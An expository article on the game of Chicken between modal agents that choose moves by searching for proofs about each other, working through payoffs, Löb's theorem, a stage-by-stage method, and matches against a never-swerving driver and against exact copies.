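# The game of Chicken between agents that act on proofs about each other

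## Chicken, and players that read each other's code

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player wants the other to give way, and both do worst if neither does. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves alone is the "chicken", and if neither swerves, both may die. Biologists call the same game Hawk–Dove, and Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to it in 1959.

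Modal combat is a way of studying games whose players are computer programs. Each program reads the other's source code, then picks its move by searching for mathematical proofs about what the other will do. Logicians and decision theorists worked this out for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating but are each tempted to cheat. Chicken looks similar, but differs in an important way because a player whose opponent is set on going straight does better to yield than to retaliate.

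### Payoffs and equilibria

Each player either swerves or goes straight. The encyclopedia article *Chicken (game)* puts these numbers on the outcomes, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Go straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The exact numbers are arbitrary. The game is Chicken because winning alone beats a tie, a tie beats losing face, and losing face beats a crash.

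A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. Chicken has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. The driver who goes straight already gets the best payoff in the table, while the one who swerves gets −1 and would get −10 by going straight instead. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and nothing in the rules of the game favours either driver.

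There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose their moves at random. Suppose the other driver goes straight with probability p. Swerving then earns −p on average. Going straight earns +1 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, which averages 1 − 11p. These are equal when p = 1/10, so two players who each go straight one time in ten are in equilibrium. In 100 plays, on average, they crash once, both swerve in 81, and only one swerves in 18. Each player averages −0.1, slightly worse than the 0 each would get if both always swerved.

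Game theorists have standard names for the four payoffs in games like this. In Chicken, the temptation T is +1 (going straight while the other player swerves), the reward R is 0 (both swerve), the sucker's payoff S is −1 (swerving alone) and the punishment P is −10 (the crash). The Prisoner's Dilemma has the order T > R > P > S, and Chicken swaps the last two to give T > R > S > P. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In Chicken, the best reply to any move is the opposite move, which makes it an anti-coordination game. A rule that copies the other player's behaviour, though respectable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, therefore has no obvious advantage in Chicken.

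### The program game

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Moshe Tennenholtz gave this set-up its usual form in 2004, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) restates it roughly as follows. There is an ordinary game and a set of programs, each of which halts and outputs a move when given the code of any program in the set. Each player submits one of these programs, each program runs with the other's code as its input, and the players receive the payoffs for the two resulting moves. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

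Some of the available programs ignore their input and always make the same move. Duclaux and colleagues use these programs to prove that any equilibrium without randomisation in the original game carries over to the game between programs. In Chicken, a program that always goes straight and one that always swerves therefore form a program equilibrium, with the same unequal payoffs as in the original game.

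The program game attracted interest because it adds equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a program known as CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and a player who replaces one of them with any other program meets defection, so the pair is a program equilibrium with an outcome that the original game could not sustain. It is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a single irrelevant comment in one copy's code makes the other defect.

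A sturdier program would respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It could find out what the opponent does by running it, but if both programs try this, they can fall into an endless regress. When program A receives B's code, it starts to run B on A's code. B starts by running A on B's code, and this inner copy of A starts by running B again. Unless something in the programs breaks the chain, no copy ever outputs a move. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, give this regress as their reason for turning to proofs.

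A proof can establish what a program does without running it. Similarly, we can prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n without checking each number, because n² + n equals n(n + 1) and one of those two factors is even. A short proof can settle the output of a program whose direct simulation would never finish, even when that program is itself looking for proofs. Whether such a proof exists is a question of logic.

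### Peano Arithmetic and Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers together with the ordinary rules of deduction. Any text can be coded as a number, including a program or a proof. "Program X, given the code of Y, outputs *swerve*" then becomes a statement about numbers, and PA may be able to prove it. "There is a PA proof of p" also becomes a statement about numbers, which logicians write as □p, and it can appear in PA proofs like any other statement about numbers.

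Everything that follows assumes that PA is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. We can therefore infer p from □p when we reason about PA from outside, but PA cannot in general make that inference itself. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Gödel showed that PA, if consistent, cannot prove ¬□⊥, the statement that PA never proves a contradiction. This creates a difficulty for programs that search for proofs. A contradictory system would prove everything, so PA can never rule out that it proves a given p, however absurd p is. Barasz and colleagues flag as essential the case of a program that always defects. PA easily proves that the program will defect, but does not prove that PA has no proof that it will cooperate.

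The remedy is to add the missing assumption. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on up to PA+n. Each system can prove that certain searches in the weaker systems find no proof.

The theorem that does most of the work in modal combat is due to Martin Löb, who published it in 1955:

> If PA proves "□p implies p", then PA proves p.

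Löb's theorem says that PA proves "□p implies p", where □p means "PA proves p", only for those p that it can prove anyway. Taking p to be a contradiction gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove a contradiction. For program games, the theorem is more useful as a way to prove outcomes. Suppose a program's code guarantees that a proof of some outcome p would bring p about. Then PA proves "□p implies p", and by Löb's theorem it proves p. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, gives a similar reason for the institute's interest in the theorem, which is that it shows the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

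*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives a version of the theorem's short proof in words. In the general form, we use a standard construction for self-reference to build a sentence Ψ that says "if PA proves Ψ, then p". We then assume that PA proves "□p implies p", and reason inside PA.

1. Suppose PA proves Ψ. Then PA also proves that it proves Ψ, since it can check its own proofs.
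2. Those two results together give a PA proof of p, by what Ψ says. So □p holds, and by the assumption p holds.
3. Steps 1 and 2 lead from "PA proves Ψ" to p. That is the very claim Ψ makes, so PA has now proved Ψ.
4. Since PA proves Ψ, it proves □Ψ as well, and from the two it proves p.

No proof in this argument has to contain a copy of itself, so the argument avoids the infinite regress of the simulating programs.

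### Modal agents, and six of them in particular

A modal agent is a program whose move depends only on which statements about its opponent's moves are provable. Barasz and colleagues define it by a formula. For an agent X there is a logical formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X swerves against Z ↔ φ(Z swerves against X),

where every mention of Z's move in φ must stand inside a □. (Their version has "cooperates" for "swerves".) More elaborate agents may also ask how Z would move against a fixed list of simpler agents. PrudentBot, which the same paper introduces for the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. Modal agents respond to behaviour alone. If PA proves that two opponents act alike against everyone, a modal agent treats them alike, however different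 their code may look. CliqueBot fails this test and so is not a modal agent.

The requirement about the □ excludes the most desirable rule for Chicken, "swerve if and only if the other goes straight". Two copies of that rule would each have to do the opposite of the other, but copies must do the same thing. Putting a □ in front of the condition removes the contradiction, because the agent then responds to what PA can prove about the other agent's move, and the other agent can make a move without PA proving that it does.

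Two agents search for nothing. NerveBot always goes straight and SwerveBot always swerves; they are the Chicken versions of DefectBot and CooperateBot. The four simplest agents that do search are these, with s for "the opponent swerves against this agent":

| Agent | Looks for a PA proof that the opponent | If it finds one | Otherwise | Swerves exactly when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | swerves | swerves | goes straight | □s |
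| CUPOD | goes straight | goes straight | swerves | ¬□¬s |
| BoldBot | goes straight | swerves | goes straight | □¬s |
| CarefulBot | swerves | goes straight | swerves | ¬□s |

These are the only four agents possible with a single search in PA for a proof about the opponent's move against them. Such an agent can try to prove either that the opponent swerves or that the opponent goes straight, and it can default to either move if the search fails. If the search succeeds, the agent must make the other move, since otherwise the search would make no difference and the agent would be equivalent to NerveBot or SwerveBot.

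FairBot and CUPOD come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both copy the move they prove their opponent will make. CUPOD is Critch and colleagues' acronym for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection"; they call FairBot with a limited proof search DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". BoldBot and CarefulBot do the opposite of the move they prove, which is the best reply to a known move in Chicken. These two differ only in what they do when they find no proof.

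The forum post *Modal Chicken* defines the rule in the BoldBot row but calls it CarefulBot. The name suits that rule badly, because the agent goes straight whenever its search fails, and it fits the last row much better. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an introduction written with the Prisoner's Dilemma in mind, uses FairBot's formula and CarefulBot's as its two examples.

No real computer could run these agents, because a search through all possible proofs might never end. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, treat them as agents that consult an oracle about what is provable, a simplification they think can be removed later. Critch and colleagues remove it for CUPOD and DUPOC by limiting the search to proofs of at most k characters, and they prove a version of Löb's theorem with a matching limit. Barasz and colleagues say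 that with the right parameters all their theorems hold for bounded programs, but Critch and colleagues, writing eight years later, are not sure that existing results establish bounded versions of every modal agent, though they call the line of work highly promising. Matches between unbounded agents are in any case much easier to work out.

### Settling a match stage by stage

Writing out a proof in PA for every match would be tedious, and it isn't necessary. Number a series of stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, and work out both players' moves at each:

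1. At stage 0, count every statement of the form □p as true. Read off each player's move from its rule.
2. At stage k, count □p as true if p held at every earlier stage, from 0 to k − 1. Read off the moves again.
3. Carry on until the moves stop changing for good. The moves they settle on are the ones the players really make.

This is not circular, because the moves at any stage depend only on □ statements, which depend only on earlier stages. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so "p held at every earlier stage" is trivially true there for every p, including contradictions.

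Take CarefulBot against SwerveBot. CarefulBot swerves unless it proves that the other swerves.

| Stage | Has SwerveBot swerved at every earlier stage? | CarefulBot | SwerveBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes (there are none) | straight | swerves |
| 1 | yes | straight | swerves |
| 2 | yes | straight | swerves |

The pattern always holds, so CarefulBot goes straight and gets +1 while SwerveBot gets −1. This matches common sense, since PA proves in a line or two that SwerveBot swerves, and CarefulBot goes straight once it finds that proof.

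The moves in that match are the same at every stage, but the later stages matter if BoldBot takes CarefulBot's place. BoldBot swerves only if it can prove that its opponent goes straight. At stage 0 everything counts as provable, so BoldBot swerves. From stage 1 on, it can no longer prove that SwerveBot goes straight, because SwerveBot did not do so at stage 0. BoldBot therefore goes straight, and this is its actual move. It swerves at stage 0 because that stage represents the possibility, which PA cannot rule out, that PA is inconsistent and proves everything.

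*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives a short proof that the moves must settle. If □p is false at some stage, then p was false at an earlier stage, which also comes before every later one. So □p can change from true to false once, but never back. An agent's move depends on finitely many □ statements, so it can change only finitely often.

We still have to show that the settled value is the true one. Barasz and colleagues prove that a match between two modal agents has only one solution consistent with both their rules, and that PA proves each move equivalent to a formula that doesn't refer to any agent and contains only □, ⊥ and words like "and" and "not". (An earlier approach to program games also looked for fixed points of this kind, but often found several or none.) By a textbook result in provability logic, such a formula reduces to some combination of ⊥, □⊥,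 □□⊥ and so on. If PA is sound, all of these are false. In the stages, □⊥ is true at stage 0 only, □□⊥ is true at stages 0 and 1, and each further □ keeps the formula true for one more stage. From some stage on, every part of the combination is therefore false, as it is in fact, so the move's value in the stages matches its actual value.

The stages also show what PA can prove. It proves a statement about a match when the statement holds at every stage, including stage 0. So PA proves "CarefulBot goes straight against SwerveBot", but not "BoldBot goes straight against SwerveBot", which is true but fails at stage 0. PA+1 does prove the second statement, because the axiom that PA is consistent amounts to ignoring stage 0. In general, a search in PA+n ignores the first n stages. Löb's theorem becomes almost obvious in these terms. Suppose "□p implies p" holds at every stage. Then p holds at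 stage 0, because □p holds there automatically. So □p holds at stage 1, and therefore p does too, and the same argument repeats for every later stage.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a forum post that settles matches by a related method, compares that method to using truth tables in ordinary logic. Logicians call the stages possible worlds, and a set of worlds with a rule about which can see which is a Kripke frame. The post interprets the worlds as levels of imagination: the real match, one player picturing the other, that player picturing the first, and so on. The arithmetic does not depend on this interpretation, but some people find it helpful.

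For the six agents, three stages are always enough. Each searching agent uses one □, so its move changes at most once, one stage after the opponent's move first contradicts the statement it is trying to prove. That contradiction appears either at stage 0 or when the opponent changes its own move. The two players cannot both be waiting for the other to change first, so if either changes, at least one does so at stage 1, and any change in response comes at stage 2. This bound is derived from the rules above, not taken from the literature. More complicated agents can take longer, but a Haskell program by LaVictoire and colleagues computes the result of any match between agents of this kind.

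### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken

The idea of players who exchange code is older than the term "program equilibrium". Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program equivalent to CliqueBot, and Howard wrote his in BASIC. Ken Binmore also discussed players who exchange their code numbers before a game, though he still thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational. In an unpublished 2012 draft, Vladimir Slepnev first showed that FairBot cooperates with itself. The general theory of modal agents came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in April 2013, and Barasz and colleagues published it in 2014.

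One of the open problems at the end of their paper is what happens in games more complicated than the Prisoner's Dilemma. They expected trouble in games with more than one outcome that reasonable players might settle on. They write that the natural counterparts of FairBot turn any finite game between themselves into a coordination or bargaining game, but give no insight into how to resolve it. Chicken seems a fair example, since it has two lopsided equilibria and each player prefers a different one.

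*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definitions to any finite game. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the two moves match and the other wins if they differ, the modal version has no equilibrium, even though players may pick their agents at random. The agents themselves are deterministic, and for any finite set of them there is another that beats every one. Determinism is also a limit in Chicken, where no single modal agent of the ordinary kind can go straight with a probability of one in ten. A comment on the post calls modal combat "increasingly deprecated" in favour of decision theory based on logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

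*Modal Chicken* is a post about this game by a self-described newcomer to the technical details. It looks for agents that always swerve against themselves and that swerve only when the opponent does not. Taken literally, no agent can do both, because one that swerves against its own copy is swerving against an opponent that swerves. The post defines NerveBot, SwerveBot, the rule now called BoldBot, and a more elaborate AstuteBot that reasons about what the opponent can prove in PA, PA+1 and PA+2. It ends by allowing that "everything I have just written is nonsense", but its results for BoldBot against NerveBot and SwerveBot are correct. Its first theorem, that BoldBot swerves against itself, is false.

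## Against a driver who never swerves

NerveBot goes straight whatever program it faces. Its opponent gets −1 if it swerves and −10 if it goes straight and they crash, so a match with NerveBot shows only whether a program swerves against a driver who never does.

### The four searching rules

FairBot searches for a PA proof that NerveBot swerves. No such proof exists, because NerveBot never swerves and PA proves only true statements, so FairBot defaults to going straight and crashes. CUPOD searches for a proof that NerveBot goes straight. NerveBot's code does nothing else, so CUPOD finds a proof almost immediately, copies the move and crashes too.

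BoldBot finds the same proof as CUPOD but makes the opposite move, so it swerves and gets −1. CarefulBot looks for the same proof as FairBot, fails to find it, and swerves by default.

The rules don't refer to payoffs, so any result about moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma carries over to Chicken once we rename the moves. Barasz and colleagues prove FairBot's result for the Prisoner's Dilemma, showing that PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. *Modal Chicken* states BoldBot's result. We derived the other two results, and those of all later matches without a named source, by applying the rules and the stage procedure.

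CUPOD and BoldBot both depend on finding a proof that the opponent goes straight, but they cannot find one for some drivers who never swerve. One example is a program that swerves only if PA proves a contradiction. It always goes straight, but PA cannot prove this, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. Against this disguised NerveBot, both searches fail, so BoldBot goes straight and crashes, while CUPOD swerves. The other two rules behave as before.

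| Rule | Payoff against NerveBot | Payoff against the disguised NerveBot |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | −10 | −10 |
| CUPOD | −10 | −1 |
| BoldBot | −1 | −10 |
| CarefulBot | −1 | −1 |

The behaviour that makes FairBot crash in Chicken helps it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose we swap the −1 and the −10 in the payoff table, so that yielding alone scores −10 and mutual refusal scores −1. The payoffs are now ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and FairBot scores 9 points more by refusing to cooperate with a defector than it would by cooperating. In Chicken, the same refusal leaves it 9 points worse off. FairBot is safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting both keeps it from being cheated and is the best reply to a defector. In Chicken, the best reply to a driver who goes straight is to swerve.

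### Two guarantees that no driver can combine

FairBot does get something for its crash. Assume, as before, that PA proves only truths.

**FairBot never swerves against a driver who goes straight.** FairBot swerves only if PA proves that the opponent swerves. What PA proves is true, so whenever FairBot swerves, the opponent does too.

**CarefulBot never crashes.** It goes straight only if PA proves that the opponent swerves. In that case the opponent does swerve, so there is no crash.

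Barasz and colleagues call an agent with the first property "unexploitable". The second argument is the same as the first, applied to a different move. Both guarantees hold against every program, modal or not. They also hold when the length of the search is limited, because they require only that the proofs an agent finds be correct, not that it find every proof. A CarefulBot that stops searching too early will swerve more often than it needs to, but it still won't crash. A BoldBot that stops too early goes straight, so it can crash.

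PA cannot prove CarefulBot's guarantee. At stage 0, which represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, CarefulBot "proves" that NerveBot swerves, so CarefulBot drives straight and hits it. Anyone who relies on CarefulBot is therefore trusting that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is.

No program can have both guarantees. Against NerveBot it must either swerve, which breaks the first, or go straight, which breaks the second. This is true however clever the program is and whether or not it uses proofs. Randomising doesn't help, since a program that swerves with probability q breaks the first guarantee with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q.

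If we have to choose based on the payoffs, CarefulBot's guarantee is the counterpart in Chicken of FairBot's safety in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though FairBot's own guarantee is the one that carries over word for word. The most any player can be sure of getting in Chicken is −1, because swerving always gets at least that and nobody can get more against NerveBot. CarefulBot never gets less than −1, while FairBot can get −10, the worst payoff in the table. Swapping −1 and −10 in the table turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma, where −1 is again the most a player can be sure of getting and FairBot never gets less.

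An agent that crashes with NerveBot also does worse against some other opponents. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of slow cooperators called WaitFairBot, one for each whole number K. WaitFairBot goes straight at every stage from 0 through K, and after that it swerves as long as its opponent has swerved at every stage from K on. Through stage K, a modal agent gets the same answers about WaitFairBot as about NerveBot. An agent that has settled by then on crashing with NerveBot therefore goes straight at stage K, and WaitFairBot never swerves.

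The paper states, without including the full proof, that in the Prisoner's Dilemma any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. It lists this result among the obstacles to defining a best modal agent, and the obstacle is real in that game because nobody wants an agent that cooperates with DefectBot. In Chicken, though, swerving is the right move against the corresponding program, which never swerves. CarefulBot swerves against WaitFairBot from stage 1 onwards, so for any K of at least 1 WaitFairBot eventually swerves too, and both get 0. FairBot and CUPOD crash with WaitFairBot. BoldBot swerves at first but goes straight once WaitFairBot has begun to swerve, and they also end up crashing.

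### Asking how the opponent treats others

The four rules check only the opponent's move against themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents need to check the opponent's moves against third parties as well. Barasz and colleagues prove that if an agent makes no such checks, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent does, so PA can also prove that FairBot cooperates with this agent. The agent's searches then return the same answers for FairBot as for CooperateBot. In Chicken, an agent of this kind must therefore give up the +1 it could take from SwerveBot if it is to swerve provably with FairBot.

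PrudentBot also checks how its opponent plays against a third agent, NerveBot. Translated to Chicken, PrudentBot swerves if PA proves that the opponent swerves against it and PA+1 proves that the opponent goes straight against NerveBot. It swerves against FairBot and its own copy, and goes straight against SwerveBot, which fails the second condition. The second search has to use PA+1 because FairBot and PrudentBot swerve against NerveBot at stage 0 and go straight only from stage 1 on. As the paper notes, if both searches used PA, PrudentBot could not cooperate with itself.

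PrudentBot crashes against NerveBot. PrudentBot swerves only when it has proved that its opponent will swerve, so it has the same guarantee as FairBot, and every program with that guarantee crashes against NerveBot.

The second condition is also a poor fit for Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it screens out opponents that cooperate with everyone, because a sensible opponent defects against DefectBot. In Chicken, a sensible driver swerves against NerveBot, so PrudentBot goes straight against it and swerves only with drivers that crash into NerveBot.

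A third-party test designed for Chicken might use FairBot instead. FairBot swerves with anyone who provably swerves with it, so a driver that goes straight against FairBot has turned down a tie. Consider a rule that swerves in either of two cases: PA proves that the opponent swerves against it, or PA+1 proves that the opponent goes straight against FairBot. Call it the third-party rule. The stages give these results:

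| Opponent | Opponent's move against FairBot | Third-party rule | Opponent | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NerveBot | straight | swerves | straight | −1, +1 |
| FairBot | swerves | swerves | swerves | 0, 0 |
| Its own copy | swerves | swerves | swerves | 0, 0 |
| BoldBot | straight | swerves | straight | −1, +1 |
| PrudentBot | swerves | straight | straight | −10, −10 |

The first three rows show the results we wanted. The rule yields to NerveBot because NerveBot provably goes straight against FairBot. When the rule plays FairBot or its own copy, both players swerve at stage 0, each then has its proof at stage 1, and the pattern continues. A much simpler rule gets the same three results without a third party. It swerves whenever PA proves that the opponent swerves or proves that the opponent goes straight. The test makes a difference against BoldBot, where the simpler rule crashes.

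Unlike NerveBot, BoldBot gives way to anyone who provably goes straight, but the third-party rule doesn't distinguish between them. Against FairBot, BoldBot swerves at stage 0 and goes straight at every later stage, so PA+1 proves that it goes straight, and the rule yields. BoldBot then has no proof that its opponent goes straight, so it goes straight and wins. Adding an exception for opponents that provably swerve against NerveBot would switch off the rule's second case against BoldBot. The rule would then act exactly as FairBot does, and FairBot and BoldBot crash.

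The match with PrudentBot is worse, because neither agent swerves and they crash. PrudentBot refuses to swerve because the third-party rule yields to NerveBot. The third-party rule does not treat PrudentBot as a driver to yield to, since PrudentBot swerves with FairBot. Each agent's test gives the wrong result about the other. Because of this crash, the third-party rule has neither of the two guarantees.

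CarefulBot does better against BoldBot with a single search. It goes straight at every stage of that match, so BoldBot proves that it goes straight and swerves, and CarefulBot scores +1. The hope in *Modal Chicken* was that AstuteBot would get this result and also swerve against NerveBot. To beat BoldBot, a driver has to go straight, and BoldBot has to be able to prove that it does.

### The opponent who can predict you

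People knew that being predictable could be an advantage in Chicken long before anyone studied it using agents that rely on proofs. A comment on the forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* jokes that if you play Chicken with God, God loses. You commit to going straight, and God sees this and must swerve. Forum discussions credit the idea to Steven Brams, a political scientist at New York University. His book *Superior Beings* (Brams 2007, first published in 1983) uses game theory to examine how a being with supernatural powers would fare in games against an ordinary person.

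Brams calls the result the paradox of omniscience. Suppose the ordinary player knows that the omniscient player will foresee his choice and make the best reply to it. If the ordinary player swerves, the omniscient player goes straight, and the ordinary player gets −1. If the ordinary player goes straight, the omniscient player swerves, and the ordinary player gets +1, his best outcome. He therefore goes straight. Because the omniscient player knows this move in advance, he is in effect moving second, which is the worse position in Chicken.

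According to Brams's chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Chicken is one of six games with this paradox, out of the 78 structurally different games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In these six, the ordinary player gets his best outcome and the omniscient player gets an inferior one. This happens only if the ordinary player knows that the other is omniscient. In two more games, the ordinary player also does better than the omniscient one but gets only his second-best outcome, and both players would prefer another outcome.

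The omniscient player loses because it combines foresight with a policy of always making the best reply, and because its opponent knows about both. BoldBot has the same two features when it plays NerveBot. Foresight alone does not cause the loss. CUPOD foresees NerveBot's move perfectly and crashes into it anyway, so a player who knew he was facing CUPOD would gain nothing by committing to go straight. We might say that CUPOD avoids being pushed around, but it loses 10 points by doing so whenever the other driver has already committed to going straight.

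The forum comment extends the argument to anyone who is merely very good at predicting. The payoffs used here determine how good the predictor must be. Let q be the probability that it predicts your move correctly, whichever move you make, and suppose it always makes the best reply to its prediction. Going straight then earns you +1 with probability q and −10 otherwise, an average of 11q − 10. Swerving earns −1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, an average of −q. Going straight is better when q is above 5/6, so swerving is better against a predictor who is right four times in five.

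Brams thought that a change in the rules could remove the omniscient player's disadvantage. In what he later called the theory of moves, the players' first choices only fix a starting point, and they can then take turns switching. Suppose both have swerved. If one switches to going straight, the other can do the same, which puts both in the worst outcome. The first player then does better by going back to swerving, and the second wins by continuing straight. A player who looks that far ahead has no reason to leave the tie. This works for a dispute in which both sides can spend some time in the worst outcome and then back out, but it is hard to apply to two cars, and the program game allows no second move. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, presumably those in which each player chooses a strategy once. He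 adds that omniscience is not the only divine property that puts a player at a disadvantage in such games.

The opponent's foresight matters because it makes a commitment visible, but there are more ordinary ways to make one visible. Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. He asks who backs up when two trucks full of dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. His main example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

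The bet works only if the buyer cannot get out of it and the seller knows about it. Schelling points out that the first condition is harder to meet than it looks, since the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. NerveBot meets both conditions more fully than most human commitments do, because its player cannot change the program once the match begins and the opponent reads the code. NerveBot also ignores its input, which gives it another advantage that Schelling describes. A negotiator who is known to be unable to receive messages cannot be deterred by the other side's commitment.

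According to a review of his book *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist of the same period, compared escalation between states to the teenage game of chicken. He used the phrase "rationality of irrationality", quoted in a Hudson Institute digest of his work, for tactics that work because a player acts irrationally or is expected to. Schelling's example is a man who comes to the door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. In the program game, the program acts irrationally and the player who submits it gains the advantage. NerveBot will crash into another NerveBot, which is a terrible reply, but a player who expects to meet BoldBot or CarefulBot may still have good reason to choose NerveBot.

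These tactics are dangerous because the other side can use them too. Schelling imagines a culture in which a certain oath is absolutely binding, so whoever swears first to a price gets it. He then supposes that the two sides bargain by letter and that an oath binds once signed. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, committing them to incompatible prices and preventing a sale. Players in a program game are in the same position, because each must submit a program before seeing the other's. If both submit NerveBot, each program can read a clear commitment in the other's code, but both players still get −10.

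## Against an exact copy

Two copies of a deterministic program run the same code on the same input, so they make the same move. In Chicken, they either both swerve and get 0 each or both go straight and get −10 each. No deterministic program can do better than 0 against its copy, so the only question is whether the two crash.

Let p be the statement "this program swerves against its copy". Because the opponent is the same program, p also says that the opponent swerves, and each of the four rules becomes a statement about its own provability. The stage procedure then gives the moves:

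| Rule | Condition on p | Stage 0 | Stage 1 onwards | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | p ↔ □p | swerves | swerves | 0 |
| CUPOD | ¬p ↔ □¬p | straight | straight | −10 |
| BoldBot | p ↔ □¬p | swerves | straight | −10 |
| CarefulBot | p ↔ ¬□p | straight | swerves | 0 |

Barasz and colleagues published the FairBot result, and Critch and colleagues published the CUPOD result for proof searches of limited length. The BoldBot result comes from the comments on *Modal Chicken*. We derived the CarefulBot result from the bot's rule.

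Modal agents respond to behaviour, not code, so the copies don't have to match letter for letter. A CarefulBot written in one programming language plays a CarefulBot written in another exactly as it plays itself, provided both search for proofs in the same system.

### FairBot swerves and CUPOD crashes

FairBot swerves against its copy exactly when PA proves p, the statement that FairBot swerves against its copy. PA proves "□p implies p", where □p means that PA proves p, because FairBot's code makes it swerve if it finds a proof of p. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves p, so both copies find a proof and swerve.

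The logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. In his 1955 paper, *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, Löb showed that it is. FairBot's p is a sentence of this kind.

Barasz and colleagues call it "a tidy logical accident" that the two agents in this proof are the same, and they give another proof that doesn't rely on this. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot swerves against the second, and B the statement that the second swerves against the first.

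1. From the two programs' rules, PA proves "□A implies B" and "□B implies A".
2. PA therefore proves that if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give "□(A and B) implies (A and B)".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

This proof uses only the part of each program's rule that makes it swerve if it finds a proof that the other swerves. The argument holds regardless of what the programs do when they find no such proof, so it also covers many pairs of programs that are not FairBots.

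People often find this result hard to believe because a crash looks just as consistent. The forum post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* describes the worry as a circle of suspicion: each player might refuse to cooperate because the other might refuse, and nothing in their rules seems to break it.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA proves p. Suppose it did not. Then we could add ¬p to PA as an axiom without creating a contradiction. The enlarged system would prove that FairBot goes straight and therefore, by FairBot's rule, that PA has no proof of p. That implies that PA plus ¬p is consistent, so the enlarged system would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do.

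In the stages, a crash would require FairBot to go straight at stage 0, but every search succeeds there, so it swerves. Barasz and colleagues attribute the asymmetry between the two outcomes to the fact that the formal system cannot rule out finding a contradiction. Two FairBots would both go straight only if their searches failed, and PA cannot prove in advance that a search will fail.

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* also gives a proof that doesn't need Löb's theorem, using a different definition of fairness, suggested by James Payor. In terms of Chicken, a player betrays its opponent if it goes straight even though PA proves that the opponent swerves. Under this definition, a fair player swerves exactly when PA proves that the opponent does not betray it.

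Suppose PA proves that a fair player's opponent swerves. Betrayal requires going straight, so PA also proves that the opponent doesn't betray the fair player. The fair player then swerves. A fair player therefore never betrays anyone. PA can carry out this argument, so when two fair players meet, PA proves that neither betrays the other, and both swerve. The post notes that Löb's theorem is still needed to show that this definition is equivalent to FairBot's. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* argues that Payor's approach is more promising for future work.

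CUPOD goes straight against its copy exactly when PA proves that the copy goes straight. PA proves "□¬p implies ¬p", where ¬p is the statement that CUPOD goes straight against its copy. Löb's theorem applies to any statement, including ¬p, so PA also proves ¬p. Each copy finds a proof that the other will go straight, so both go straight and crash. The two-agent proof also works here, with "goes straight" in place of "swerves" throughout.

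CUPOD crashes against an exact copy of itself. It swerves unless it has a proof that its opponent will go straight, and against its copy it always has one, so both go straight. Critch and colleagues prove that CUPOD never goes straight against a driver who swerves, but that guarantee doesn't prevent this crash, because the copy doesn't swerve.

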